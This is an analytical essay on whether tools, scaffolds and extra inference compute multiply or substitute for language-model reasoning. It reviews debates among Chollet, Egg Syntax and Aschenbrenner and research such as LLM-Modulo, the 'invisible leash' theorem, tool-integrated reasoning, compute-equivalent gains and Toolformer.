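Another reply is that common tools may need only narrow training. Most office work relies on a few tools, such as a search engine, a spreadsheet and a code editor, and developers can train models on very many examples of their use, as they did with Olmo 3. Patel made a similar point about people when he interviewed Chollet, saying that children drill the same kinds of algebra problem for years before they can do mathematics. Chollet agreed that reasoning needs memorised building blocks, but objected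 to systems that have the blocks and cannot combine them in new ways.

In a later talk, summarised in *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, Chollet also argued that much of the apparent progress in areas where models had been weak came from human annotators patching individual failures. He called these repairs superficial and brittle, and thought they took too much labour to extend to everything. This objection is stronger for some tools than for others. Training can cover a calculator's few uses, but a search engine has endless uses, and a model may learn the exact format of a search request from examples without learning which of two conflicting pages to trust.

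Defenders of narrow training can answer that most valuable work is not new. A model that handled the 99 familiar problems in every 100 and passed the other one to a person would be very useful without being fully general. But it would first have to identify the unfamiliar problem. Critics rightly object that models don't reliably identify the limits of their own knowledge, and training on common tools doesn't solve this. A model that misjudges its limits will sometimes apply a familiar routine to a problem that only looks familiar.

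### Why Egg Syntax changed position

By November 2024, Egg Syntax thought that new results had weakened all three main pieces of evidence against general reasoning. The most important result came from Kambhampati's own group, which found that o1-preview, a model OpenAI had trained to think at length before answering, solved nearly all the ordinary blocks-world problems and just over half of the disguised ones. Models had also improved on the ARC puzzles.

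The evidence on scheduling weakened almost immediately, when a reader of the June essay found errors in the test. One problem asked for a 14-day trip with five days in Bucharest, four in London and seven in Reykjavik, which adds up to 16. It can be solved only if a travel day counts as a full day in both cities. Another solution relied on a travel time that the question didn't give. Errors in the test may therefore explain some of the apparent reasoning failures.

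In *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners*, Egg Syntax concluded that language models could probably reason in general and that forecasters should expect powerful AI sooner. Egg Syntax acknowledged that o1-preview used far more computing power per answer than earlier models but did not think this mattered, because the question was whether such models could reason at all. Kambhampati's group put o1-preview in a new category, "large reasoning models", which still allows the claim that ordinary language models cannot plan. Egg Syntax regarded this as moving the goalposts. The distinction matters for claims about models without the training that large reasoning models receive, but it does little to support predictions that AI companies' next models would fall short.

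Egg Syntax's new claim was more modest than the essay's title suggests. In the discussion below the essay, Egg Syntax explained that o1-preview had undermined the best evidence that language models cannot reason about new problems at all, but still expected the model to give unreliable answers and to be incapable of some individual steps. This position rejects the strong version of the counter-argument but accepts much of the weak one.

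By the time of *General Reasoning in LLMs*, an introduction to the series of essays, Egg Syntax considered the question answered and saw no fundamental limit in the design of language models that would keep them from human-level ability. The essay mentions a further experiment in which models did scientific research in small invented domains, though not reliably. Egg Syntax expects them to become reliable at this, as models have tended to do with other tasks they could at first manage only occasionally.

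One reader was not persuaded by the generalization from blocks to the wider world. The reader argued that people built the environment a model works in, including the language it reasons in and the software that turns its words into actions. Much of a highly capable system's intelligence might have to go into that scaffold, and building it could be harder than getting a model to reason in words. Egg Syntax replied that many confident predictions about what language models would never do had already failed, and asked for a specific, testable limit.

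In June, Egg Syntax was unsure whether models could reason in general, but by November thought they probably could. This change of view does not depend on tools. O1-preview solved the blocks-world problems without a planner or code interpreter, and its advantage over earlier models came from training and longer thinking. Someone can agree with Egg Syntax's November view and still hold, with Kannegieter, that a model needs general reasoning before it can use a tool well.

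## The view that tools multiply reasoning instead of replacing it

The third position in the dispute is that tools and reasoning are mostly complements. Economists call two things complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes when one can replace the other. If a model needs general reasoning to use a tool well, the same tool should be more useful to a model that reasons better. Supporters of this view agree with Aschenbrenner that tools can add a great deal, and with his critics that the benefit depends on the model's judgement.

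Goemans, Altman and colleagues, of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, make a version of this argument in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026). They worry that safety tests run before a model's release will miss what people later build around it. They divide the improvements that don't come from a better base model into inference gain, systems gain and asset gain.

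Inference gain comes from using more compute while the model answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Systems gain comes from tools, scaffolds, elaborate prompts and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Google's Big Sleep, which gives a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to find a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. Asset gain comes from giving a model something its developer doesn't have, such as classified data or specialised hardware. A government could give a model its list of undisclosed software flaws, so the model wouldn't have to find them itself.

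Most of the dispute about tools concerns systems gain. Goemans and colleagues hold that as models become more competent, basic additions help less, while complex systems, in which a model uses many tools over many turns, can help more. They support this with an example rather than measurements, citing the elaborate scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in autumn 2025. They also consider the objection that the base model still limits what any scaffold can achieve, since Big Sleep and similar successes used models at or near the frontier. They don't dispute this, but reply that more people will be able to do dangerous things as widely available models improve. The objection supports the view that tools multiply reasoning, because it implies that complex systems need strong models.

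The benefit of extra inference compute also seems to depend on the model. Goemans and colleagues note that it did little for earlier models, and that reinforcement learning made later ones better able to use it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared generations of models at different token budgets. The newer models did better mainly because they could solve more of the tasks and solved them more reliably. Needing fewer tokens contributed much less.

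### A worked example

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Let q be the chance that a model uses a tool correctly at some step of a job, which includes noticing that it needs the tool, making the right request and reading the result properly. If it does, it completes the step with probability t. If it doesn't, it succeeds at a lower rate u, the same rate as without the tool. Its overall chance of success is

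P = q·t + (1 − q)·u.

If the tool is very good, with t = 0.99, and u is 0.3, a model with q = 0.6 succeeds on 71% of single steps and a model with q = 0.95 succeeds on 96%. If a job has ten such steps and a single failure ruins it, the weaker model finishes 3% of jobs (0.714^10) and the stronger one finishes 63% (0.9555^10). Without the tool, both would finish about six jobs in a million.

Improving the tool also helps the stronger model more. With an earlier version of the tool that worked 90% of the time, the weaker model would have finished 1.6% of jobs and the stronger one 25%. Raising the tool's reliability to 99% adds about two percentage points to the weaker model's completion rate and 38 to the stronger model's.

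A calculator gives the opposite result on simple arithmetic. Almost any model trained to use one will call it to multiply 4,817 by 3,962 and copy the numbers correctly, so q is close to 1 for both weak and strong models. Suppose the weak model gets 30% of such problems right without the calculator and the strong one gets 90%. With it, both get about 99%. Here the tool is a substitute, because it closes nearly all of the gap between the two models.

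Both cases follow from the same equation. Subtracting the unaided rate u from P gives the gain from the tool:

gain = q(t − u).

A better model usually has a higher q, which increases the gain, and a higher u, which reduces it. With a simple tool, q is already near its maximum, so as models improve, mostly u rises and the gain shrinks. With a complex system on hard tasks, u stays low for a long time while q rises, so the gain grows. This would explain why Goemans and colleagues expect diminishing returns from basic additions and increasing returns from complex ones.

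The gain from a tool can also rise and then fall as models get stronger. Suppose a weak model succeeds unaided 10% of the time and uses the tool correctly 20% of the time, while the figures are 30% and 80% for a middling model and 90% and 98% for a strong one. The tool adds 18 percentage points to the weak model's success rate, 55 to the middling model's and 9 to the strong model's.

The equation overestimates how well weak models do with tools because it leaves out the harm from misuse. A model that misuses a search engine may believe a false page and do worse than if it had never searched. If misuse lowered the success rate from 30% to 10%, a model would have to use the tool correctly at least 22% of the time to do as well as it would without it.

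### The unhobbling overhang

In a forum discussion about whether AI models had reached a plateau at the level of GPT-4, the writer nostalgebraist made a related argument that pre-training and unhobbling may be complements. In nostalgebraist's reading, Aschenbrenner treats them as substitutes, meaning that a developer can increase what users get from a model by doing more of either, even without the other. If they are complements, developers may have to invent new ways to bring out what a model can do each time they train a much better base model. If they reuse the previous generation's methods, most of the new abilities will stay hidden, and pre-training will seem to give diminishing returns even though the model is smarter. The writer calls this an "unhobbling overhang".

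The old methods may fall short because nobody designed them for the new abilities. No one put much effort into letting GPT-2 use a computer, since it was too weak to do anything useful with one. More advanced abilities also tend to involve longer tasks and more interaction with the outside world. Models already score close to the maximum on many short tests, so a model that has just become good enough to operate a computer may show no visible improvement until someone builds the software it needs to do so.

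AI companies at the time were reporting diminishing returns from pre-training while investing in computer use and in models like o1 that think at length. If these investments complement pre-training, it may have been working all along, and the companies were removing the bottleneck that hid its results. If they substitute for it instead, the companies were looking for something to make up for its failure.

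Aschenbrenner's view is closer to this one than it seems. He counts progress in orders of magnitude, so a technique worth ten times the compute multiplies any model's effective compute by ten. It is an open question whether that factor is the same for every model or grows with the model's ability. He also expects an AI remote worker to need a somewhat better base model than GPT-4. But in Situational Awareness he describes many unhobbling gains as "obvious low-hanging fruit", which is hard to reconcile with a need for new research at every generation.

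Like hobbling itself, an overhang can be used to excuse any disappointing model, but it becomes testable once a new method exists. Researchers can apply the method to an older and a newer base model, and if there was an overhang, the newer one should gain more. The support nostalgebraist offered was mostly personal experience with models that seemed limited less by their intelligence than by the assistant character developers had trained them to play. According to a later comment, reasoning models had supplied three of the four improvements nostalgebraist had said would be worth paying extra for. That is encouraging for the idea, but it doesn't show whether stronger base models gained more from the change.

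### What each view predicts

The three views make different predictions about what happens when a weaker and a stronger model receive the same tool.

| View | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap between them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models are held back by how people use them | Gains a lot, and may match the stronger model without the tool | Gains by about the same factor | Stays about the same, measured in effective compute |
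| Using tools well already takes general reasoning | Gains on familiar work only | Gains on unfamiliar work only if it can already reason in general | Widens on unfamiliar work if only the stronger model can reason in general |
| Tools and reasoning are complements | Gains from simple tools, but little from complex ones | Gains little from simple tools, but a lot from complex ones | Narrows with simple tools and widens with complex ones |

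The critics and the supporters of the complement view expect similar results on hard problems. They disagree about whether a model either has general reasoning or lacks it. If general reasoning comes in degrees, the critics' milder claim, that models' judgment is poor but not useless, amounts to the complement view.

A test of these predictions needs tasks that the stronger model often fails without the tool. If that model already scores 95%, it can gain at most five percentage points, so almost any tool will look like a substitute for reasoning.

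In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five Qwen and five DeepSeek models on programming tasks, running each model in two scaffolds. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model little more than a command line, while OpenCode is a full product with many more tools and components.

On 300 problems from SWE-bench Pro, where a model must fix a reported fault in existing software, OpenCode's advantage fell from about 6 percentage points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode did little for DeepSeek-R1, helped the middle models more, and made almost no difference to the strongest, which scored 34.3% with it and 33.7% without it. Hu and colleagues suggest that weak models cannot use a complex scaffold reliably, while strong ones can solve many of the problems without one.

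ProgramBench is more open-ended. A model has to write a whole program from scratch, often tens of thousands of lines long, that behaves like an existing one. Only the newest models consistently benefited from the OpenCode scaffold. Across all 200 tasks, it raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 8.8 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 7.3. OpenCode was therefore close to a substitute for reasoning on repairs but a complement to it on new programs, as the complement view predicts.

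Recent models may need less help with repairs because of practice rather than better reasoning. Repair tasks have been popular for years, and Hu and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models specifically on them. The comparison of all ten models on ProgramBench used only 70 tasks, and a third test that showed a similar pattern used 54, so the exact point at which a model starts to benefit is uncertain.

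Stronger models don't benefit from every kind of complexity. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of agents in 260 configurations, keeping the tools, prompts and compute the same. Teams did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis that they could split into parts, and up to 70% worse on planning tasks in which each step depended on earlier ones. Extra agents tended to make things worse once a single agent could already solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Kim and colleagues think this is because the overhead of coordinating a team outweighs the benefit when a single agent already does well. Their statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, so the 45% threshold is a rough guide. Still, these results suggest that many multi-agent systems would not help a strong model,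 although Goemans and colleagues name such systems as a source of increasing returns.

### Judgement from outside the model

A weak model may be useful before its reasoning improves if people or other programs can supply the judgement it lacks. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that language models cannot plan or check plans by themselves but are good at suggesting them. They proposed leaving the checking to software that does it reliably.

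In LLM-Modulo, a language model proposes a plan for a problem and translates it into the formats used by a set of checking programs, called critics. Hard critics test whether the plan is correct, for instance whether each action is possible at its point in the plan and whether the total cost stays within budget. Soft critics evaluate style or preference, and can be language models. A critic may reject the plan without explanation, list its errors or suggest a repair. A controller combines these responses into a new prompt, and the model tries again. The system returns a plan only when every hard critic accepts it.

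An expert helps build the critics once for each domain, such as travel or logistics, and a user fills in missing details once for each problem. Kambhampati and colleagues deliberately keep people out of the loop itself, because a person who keeps prompting until the answer looks right may be doing the reasoning without realising it. The horse Clever Hans similarly seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions.

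GPT-4 alone solved about 35% of blocks-world problems. With a standard plan checker as the critic, language models of the GPT-4 era reached 82% on blocks world within 15 rounds, and 70% on a logistics test. On the disguised version of blocks world, the system reached only about 10%, because the models rarely suggested a plausible plan. Later results from o1-preview have made it outdated to claim that language models cannot plan, but the 10% is still a useful example of how a checker depends on the model's suggestions.

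If each guess has an independent probability g of being right, a model with 15 guesses and a perfect checker finds a correct plan with probability 1 − (1 − g)^15. The chance of success is 14% when g is 1%, 79% when g is 10%, and almost 100% when g is 90%, but it stays at zero when g is zero. The checker replaces the model's judgement about which plan is right, but the model still has to generate a correct one. Real guesses are not independent, since a model often repeats its mistakes, and GPT-4's 82% on blocks world is well below what the formula would give.

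The main drawback is that someone has to write the critics. A critic for a travel budget just adds up prices, and Kambhampati and colleagues found that language models could write many of the travel-planning critics themselves. A critic for a factory or a space mission may need a detailed simulator. The guarantee also covers only what is in the critic's description of the world, so a plan that passes may still fail because of something the expert left out. And if an ordinary planning program can solve the problem, it may do so with a small fraction of the computing power. LLM-Modulo is most attractive where no such program exists but a checker can still be built. For many workplace decisions, nobody knows how to write a checker, such as one that tests whether a proposed explanation for falling sales is right.

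A scaffold can also correct a model's judgement about how much to investigate. Hu and colleagues studied how Qwen3.7-Max tested the programs it had to copy on ProgramBench. With a minimal scaffold, it ran 133 tests on one program without covering that program's main functions, and its copy passed 25% of the final checks. With a fuller scaffold that included specialised helper agents, it ran 43 tests and its copy passed 68%. On another program, it stopped after three tests with the minimal scaffold. The fuller scaffold led it to run 45, which raised its score from 62% to 75%.

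A stronger model can replace the person who builds the scaffold. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) had models build scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. GPT-5.4-mini gained about 17 percentage points from a scaffold it built for itself, but the highest scores required a stronger builder. The best scaffolds turned regularities in the test questions into fixed procedures, such as extracting what each character in a story believed and then working out the answer with ordinary code. Having a model build the scaffold lowers the cost of expert labour, but the stronger model has to do the reasoning in advance, which is possible only for kinds of question known beforehand.

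## Whether a tool can give a model an ability it lacked

Aschenbrenner counts tools among the changes that release abilities a model already has. If tools do only that, each model has a ceiling that no tool can raise. But a tool might let a model solve problems it could never solve alone, however often it tried. Much of the research on this question starts from reinforcement learning on text, because many researchers suspect that this kind of training has such a ceiling.

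### The invisible leash

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) studies reinforcement learning in which a program marks each answer right or wrong. The model learns only from answers it produces itself. In the common versions of this training, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If every answer is wrong, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. With groups of eight, a model that is right 10% of the time will produce at least one right answer in 57% of groups, while a model that is right once in 10,000 attempts will do so in fewer than one group in a thousand.

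Wu and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let q(y | x) be the probability that the starting model writes the text y in reply to problem x, and let π(y | x) be the probability after training. The support of a model is the set of correct texts to which it gives a probability above zero. According to the theorem,

supp(π) ⊆ supp(q),

so training adds no correct text that the starting model could not have produced. In the idealised case, training only changes the weights:

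π(y | x) ∝ q(y | x) · exp(β · R(x, y)).

Here R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β sets how strongly training favours reward. Suppose a model finds one correct solution 3% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training multiplies the weight of both by 100. After rescaling, the model gives the first solution about 60% of the time and the second about 20%. The first is still three times as likely as the second, and any solution that had zero probability before training still has zero probability, a constraint called the "invisible leash".

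Taken literally, the theorem does not apply to ordinary language models, because they give every possible next token a nonzero probability, which puts every text in the support. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and define empirical support as the set of correct texts whose probability exceeds a small threshold ε, such as one in 10,000. They prove a weaker limit, that texts below the threshold stay rare as long as training keeps the model close to where it started and includes little deliberate exploration.

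Researchers estimate the limits of what a model can solve with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. If training raises pass@1 but not pass@256, it has made the model more reliable without enabling it to solve new problems. Wu and colleagues followed a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters through 300 steps of training. Its pass@256 on a set of Olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. Within 256 attempts, it could solve five problems it hadn't solved before training, but could no longer solve 61 that it had. For every model they tested, losses outnumbered gains across its combined benchmarks, even though accuracy on single attempts improved.

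Other researchers dispute how far this result extends. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on simple steps can build complex solutions that the starting model lacked. Accuracy per step compounds, as in Douglas and Bricken's argument about planning. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time completes a 20-step solution about once in a million attempts, far below the threshold of one in 10,000. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy per step to 95%, it will complete the same solution 36% of the time.

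*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a consensus between these positions, that training mostly sharpens what a model can already do but may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence. A later paper, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), supports the view that training keeps a model within its existing abilities. It reports that training changed which answers the model gave without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (November 2026) treats the question as open. This kind of training strongly tends to keep a model within its existing abilities, but a model can sometimes move beyond them.

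### Asking instead of guessing

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, accept the leash for text and argue that tools break it. They define support more broadly, as the set of all transcripts that a model can produce, right or wrong. A transcript includes whatever a tool returns. They compare the same language model with and without a tool, and their theorem says that for some problems and some threshold ε,

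supp_ε(text only) ⊂ supp_ε(with tool).

The first half of the proof is that a model with a tool can still write anything it could write without one, because it can choose not to call the tool.

For the second half, Lin and Xu imagine a tool known as a random oracle. Given an input, it returns a string of m bits, which it picks at random the first time and repeats whenever it gets the same input again. The problem requires the oracle's output for a particular input. A model that can call the oracle gets the string by asking. A text-only model has to guess, and its guess is right with probability 2^−m. If the model with the tool produces a certain correct transcript with probability p, the text-only model produces it with probability

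q = p · 2^−m.

With m = 20 and p = 0.3, q is about three in ten million. A threshold of one in 10,000 lies between p and q, so the transcript is in the empirical support of the model with the tool but not in that of the text-only model. The ratio of p to q grows without limit as the string gets longer.

How much this proves about a real tool depends on what the tool supplies. A search engine can return this morning's exchange rate, which a model without one could only guess. A Python interpreter only computes what follows from the program it runs. Lin and Xu offer SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data, as a practical counterpart of the oracle. But the SHA-256 algorithm is public, so a text-only model could in principle work through it step by step, given enough time. The argument for an interpreter therefore has to be about how long the work would take without one.

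The first half of the proof is also less reliable in practice, because a model can do worse when a tool is available, even if it doesn't call it. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Python to Qwen3-30B-Thinking, an open model trained to think at length, on hard competition problems. It made almost no calls, yet its accuracy fell from 66% to 58%, and its pass@4, the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts, fell from 79% to 68%. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) calls successes lost without a tool call "schema harm". Lin and Xu are right that some policy for using the tool preserves everything the model could do before, but a given model may not follow that policy until developers train it to.

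### Ten million checks

Suppose a problem requires checking every whole number up to ten million for some property. A Python loop can do this in a few dozen tokens, whether it covers ten numbers or ten million. A text-only model using the same method has to write out every check, which would take 100 million tokens at ten tokens per check. Lin and Xu call this difference token efficiency. They limited responses to 16,384 tokens in their experiments, which leaves room for about 1,600 checks.

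This leads to the paper's second theorem, about feasible support. All transcripts that use the same algorithm count as one strategy. A strategy is in a model's feasible support under a budget of B tokens if the model can produce at least one transcript that carries it out in B tokens or fewer, counting the prompt, the model's own text and everything that passes to and from the tool. The number of tokens needed for a strategy such as the loop grows with the size of the problem for a text-only model, but barely changes for a model with Python. So for any budget B, there is a problem size at which some strategies fit within the budget only with the tool.

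The theorem is about strategies, though, and a problem may have several. To add up the whole numbers to ten million, a text-only model needs no loop, because the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives 50,000,005,000,000 in one line. The interpreter lets the model solve a new problem only if the model can't find a shorter method without it. Running time is also a limit. A computer can do ten million simple checks in seconds, but a loop over every ordering of 30 objects would not finish in any practical amount of time, so the model would first have to think of a way to narrow the search.

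A tool can also lift a limit on memory. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) studied state space models, an alternative to the standard design of language models that needs less computation because its memory has a fixed size. Such a model has a limited number of internal states, so it can give only a limited number of different outputs. In addition problems, by contrast, the number of possible sums grows tenfold with every digit. Malach and colleagues prove that the model must start to fail once problems exceed some length, even with a long chain of thought or a single tool call. If it can read and write an external memory any number of times, it can learn to carry out any computable procedure, provided that its training examples show the procedure step by step.

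In one experiment, researchers trained a small state space model to do long addition on numbers of up to five digits, using a tool for looking back at earlier digits. It then added 1,000-digit numbers without error. The model could not have done this without the tool, but the researchers had also included every step of the algorithm in the training examples.

Similarly, *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory* shows that a model's number of parameters limits how many facts it can memorise, but not how many it can look up.

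### The experiments on competition mathematics

Lin and Xu tested their claims on Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. They gave it a Python interpreter and trained it with reinforcement learning on 10,000 math problems. They then tested it on the American AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025, which have 30 problems each, and on 512 of the hardest problems from Omni-MATH, an Olympiad-level collection. The model had up to 256 attempts at each problem.

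| Benchmark | Measure | Text only | With Python |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | pass@1 | 63.3% | 78.3% |
| | pass@16 | 83.1% | 90.2% |
| | pass@256 | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | pass@1 | 51.8% | 68.4% |
| | pass@16 | 76.1% | 91.2% |
| | pass@256 | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH, 512 problems | pass@1 | 35.9% | 51.3% |
| | pass@16 | 55.7% | 72.3% |
| | pass@256 | 68.4% | 82.0% |

If Python had only made the model more reliable, the text-only model should have caught up as the number of attempts grew, but it did not. On the AIME papers, the remaining gap at 256 attempts is only two or three problems, so the stronger evidence comes from Omni-MATH. There, the model with Python solved about 79 problems (15.4% of the set) that the text-only model missed in all 256 attempts, and missed about nine (1.8%) that the text-only model solved.

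Counting problem by problem matters because average scores can mislead. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) reports that many apparent gains from tools fall on cases the model could already solve by chain of thought. Such gains may be useful, but they are not evidence of a new ability.

However, the text-only model was the ordinary Qwen3-8B, without Lin and Xu's extra reinforcement learning, so some of the gain may come from the training rather than the tool. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that training on text alone would not have raised pass@256 much, but they tested other models.

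In a cleaner test, Cheng and colleagues trained the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to use Python, then ran it with and without the interpreter. On APEX 2025, a collection of Olympiad problems on which most open models score near zero, the model made eight attempts at each problem and got 16.7% right with Python and none without it. On four other sets of competition problems, Python added between 8 and 11.5 percentage points. The model's text-only scores on all five sets were at least as good as before the training, so the training had not simply made it dependent on the tool.

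Training can also make a model depend on a tool, though. When Cheng and colleagues trained a smaller model only on examples with tool calls and then took the tool away, its accuracy on one set of problems fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. The model kept writing programs and made up their output. It needed the interpreter to use its new ability, and without it did worse than before the training. Mixing text-only examples into the training brought accuracy back to 49.0%.

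### Problems that need insight

Lin and Xu found that Python helped even on math problems poorly suited to computation. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro score each of the 512 Omni-MATH problems for "algorithmic friendliness", given the problem and an outline of its solution. A score of 5 means that a textbook algorithm solves the problem directly, a 3 means that computation works only after a significant mathematical insight, and a 1 means that the problem is too abstract for computation to solve. Python helped most on problems with high scores, but it also raised pass@256 by about 9% on problems that scored 2.5 or less.

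One of their examples shows how insight and computation can combine. A polygon has m sides of length a and n sides of a different length b, and all its corners lie on a circle of radius a + b. For how many pairs of m and n up to 100 can such a polygon exist? The model first reduced the geometry to an equation in one unknown, x = a/(a + b):

m · arcsin(x/2) + n · arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π.

The model then wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs for a solution and counted 940. Without Python, the model could not have tested that many pairs in the space it had, but Python could not have found the equation for it. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their own model's successful solutions, which used code more often to explore small cases or search through possibilities than to do exact arithmetic.

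A right answer doesn't prove that the model had the insight, however. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) tested seven models on 1,000 competition problems for which Python is helpful but not sufficient. With Python, average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3%. GPT-5 then judged the reasoning in solutions with correct answers. It rated the text-only solution better slightly more often, 52.4% of the time on average, and did so more often as the number of tool calls rose. In the weaker solutions, the model had tried many numbers and treated the pattern as a proof.

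The difference in reasoning is small, and it was reversed for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models whose accuracy improved most with Python. Still, it suggests another interpretation of Lin and Xu's result. On some problems that seem to need insight, Python may have let the model find the answer by numerical search instead. That is a new ability to get answers, but it would not help with a problem that asks for a proof.

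### From a possible solution to a found one

Lin and Xu's theorems show that a solution exists within the model's reach, but not that the model will find it. The proof starts from a transcript that the model with the tool already produces with reasonable probability p, so it assumes that the model writes the right call. If the model writes that call only once in 100,000 attempts, the probability of the solution is below a threshold of one in 10,000 even with the tool. Experiments are needed to measure how often models call the right tool at the right time.

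Cheng and colleagues describe a 30-billion-parameter model that had the same code interpreter before and after extra training, but solved a counting problem only after it. Before the training, the model worked in text and reached 75.625, which cannot be right for a count. Late in its work, it wrote one program that contained the same false assumptions. The program hid the error by rounding the result down, and the model answered 75. After the training, the model ran code at several points, corrected its reasoning as it went and reached the right answer, 88.

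Training can make useful tool calls more common, and a tool may expand what a model can learn from training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most require new reasoning give a model no reward to learn from, so something outside the model has to help first. A tool can provide that help. If an interpreter raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in a million to one in 20, groups of eight answers will often contain a success, and reinforcement learning can build on it.

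But training may also settle on the wrong approach. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training can reinforce a wrong step and get stuck on it when that step sometimes leads to the right answer. Whether this happens depends on how often the model chose the right step before training.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested whether training with a tool lets a model do more with that tool than it already could. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a search tool and questions such as the nationality of a certain film's director. The model has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality, so it can't answer with a single search, however many attempts it gets. They allowed 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, with up to five rounds of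 searching per attempt.

The starting model solved 77 of the 100 search questions at least once. After reinforcement learning it solved 81, gaining five and losing one. A version trained to imitate expert searches on the same 200 training questions solved only 73. On a single attempt, the model trained with reinforcement learning did slightly worse than the starting model, scoring 33.5% against 36.3%. It did better only when given several attempts, the reverse of what Wu and colleagues found for text. On 100 mathematics problems without the tool, reinforcement learning did not change the total number solved.

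Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with tools can teach new capabilities. Yet they also describe the mechanism as reweighting, in which the model comes to favour search strategies it already had, especially those that lead to better reasoning about the results. The evidence for new capabilities is also thin. The trained model solved only five questions that the starting model had not, and failed one that the starting model had solved. On the mathematics problems, it gained three and lost three. If the starting model had a 1% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, it would still have a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts, so some of the five gains may have been within its reach from the start.

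## What a tool is worth compared with a larger model

Someone who wants a higher score can give a model a tool or train a larger model. Both cost money, so a forecaster needs to know how much extra training a tool is worth. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys techniques that improve a model after its main training: tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. These techniques help on different tests, and five points may be much harder to gain on one test than on another, so the survey converts each gain into the extra training compute that would produce the same improvement.

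### The compute-equivalent gain

The conversion has four steps.

1. Measure the score p of a model that took training compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the score p* of the same model with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to score p*.
4. Divide to get the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG:

CEG = C′ / C.

If a model with a tool scores as well as a tool-free model trained with five times the compute, the tool's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) on that test is 5. The definition assumes that developers use their compute well, balancing model size against the amount of training text.

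Step 3 is the hard one, because developers rarely train the same design at many sizes with everything else equal. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and relied on published scores. Sometimes they fitted a curve. In one case, a better way of checking solutions to maths problems added 8 points, while a model with about 200 times the training compute had scored 20 points higher. If each tenfold increase in compute always adds the same number of points, those 8 points are worth

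200^(8/20) ≈ 8 times the compute.

More often, they looked for a case where a smaller model using the technique had beaten a larger one. The ratio of the two models' compute then gives a lower bound on the CEG, since the larger model would have needed even more compute to match the smaller one.

### How Toolformer learned to call tools

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) started with GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and gave it a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search engine and a system that answers factual questions. They wanted the model to learn where calling a tool would help, without having to pay people to label many examples.

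They showed GPT-J a handful of written examples and had it propose tool calls at likely points in a large collection of web pages. They ran every proposed call and kept those whose results helped GPT-J predict the next few words. One page gave the length of the Nile as 6,853 kilometres. Just before the number, GPT-J proposed asking a question-answering system for the river's length. The system returned the right figure, and they kept the call. Another page mentioned 85 patients and, in brackets, 23%. GPT-J proposed dividing 85 by 23, which gives a meaningless 3.70, and the filter removed the call.

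The filter works on prediction loss, which is high when the actual text surprises the model. Let L(z) be GPT-J's loss on the words after the call when the researchers put the text z in front of the passage. They calculated

L⁺ = L(call and result)

L⁻ = min(L(nothing), L(call without its result))

and kept the call if L⁻ − L⁺ was at least τ, a threshold that they chose for each tool. Only the next five tokens counted, and the nearest counted most. L⁻ allows for a call without its result because a question can give a hint by itself. A question about the length of the Nile makes it likelier that a length comes next, whatever the tool returns. For the Nile call, the difference was 2.08. For the division, it was −0.02.

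The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-J on the same pages with the surviving calls inserted to produce Toolformer. The method needs little human work but a lot of text, since more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

### Toolformer against GPT-3

Schick and colleagues compared Toolformer with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and had no tools. They also ran Toolformer with its tool calls turned off.

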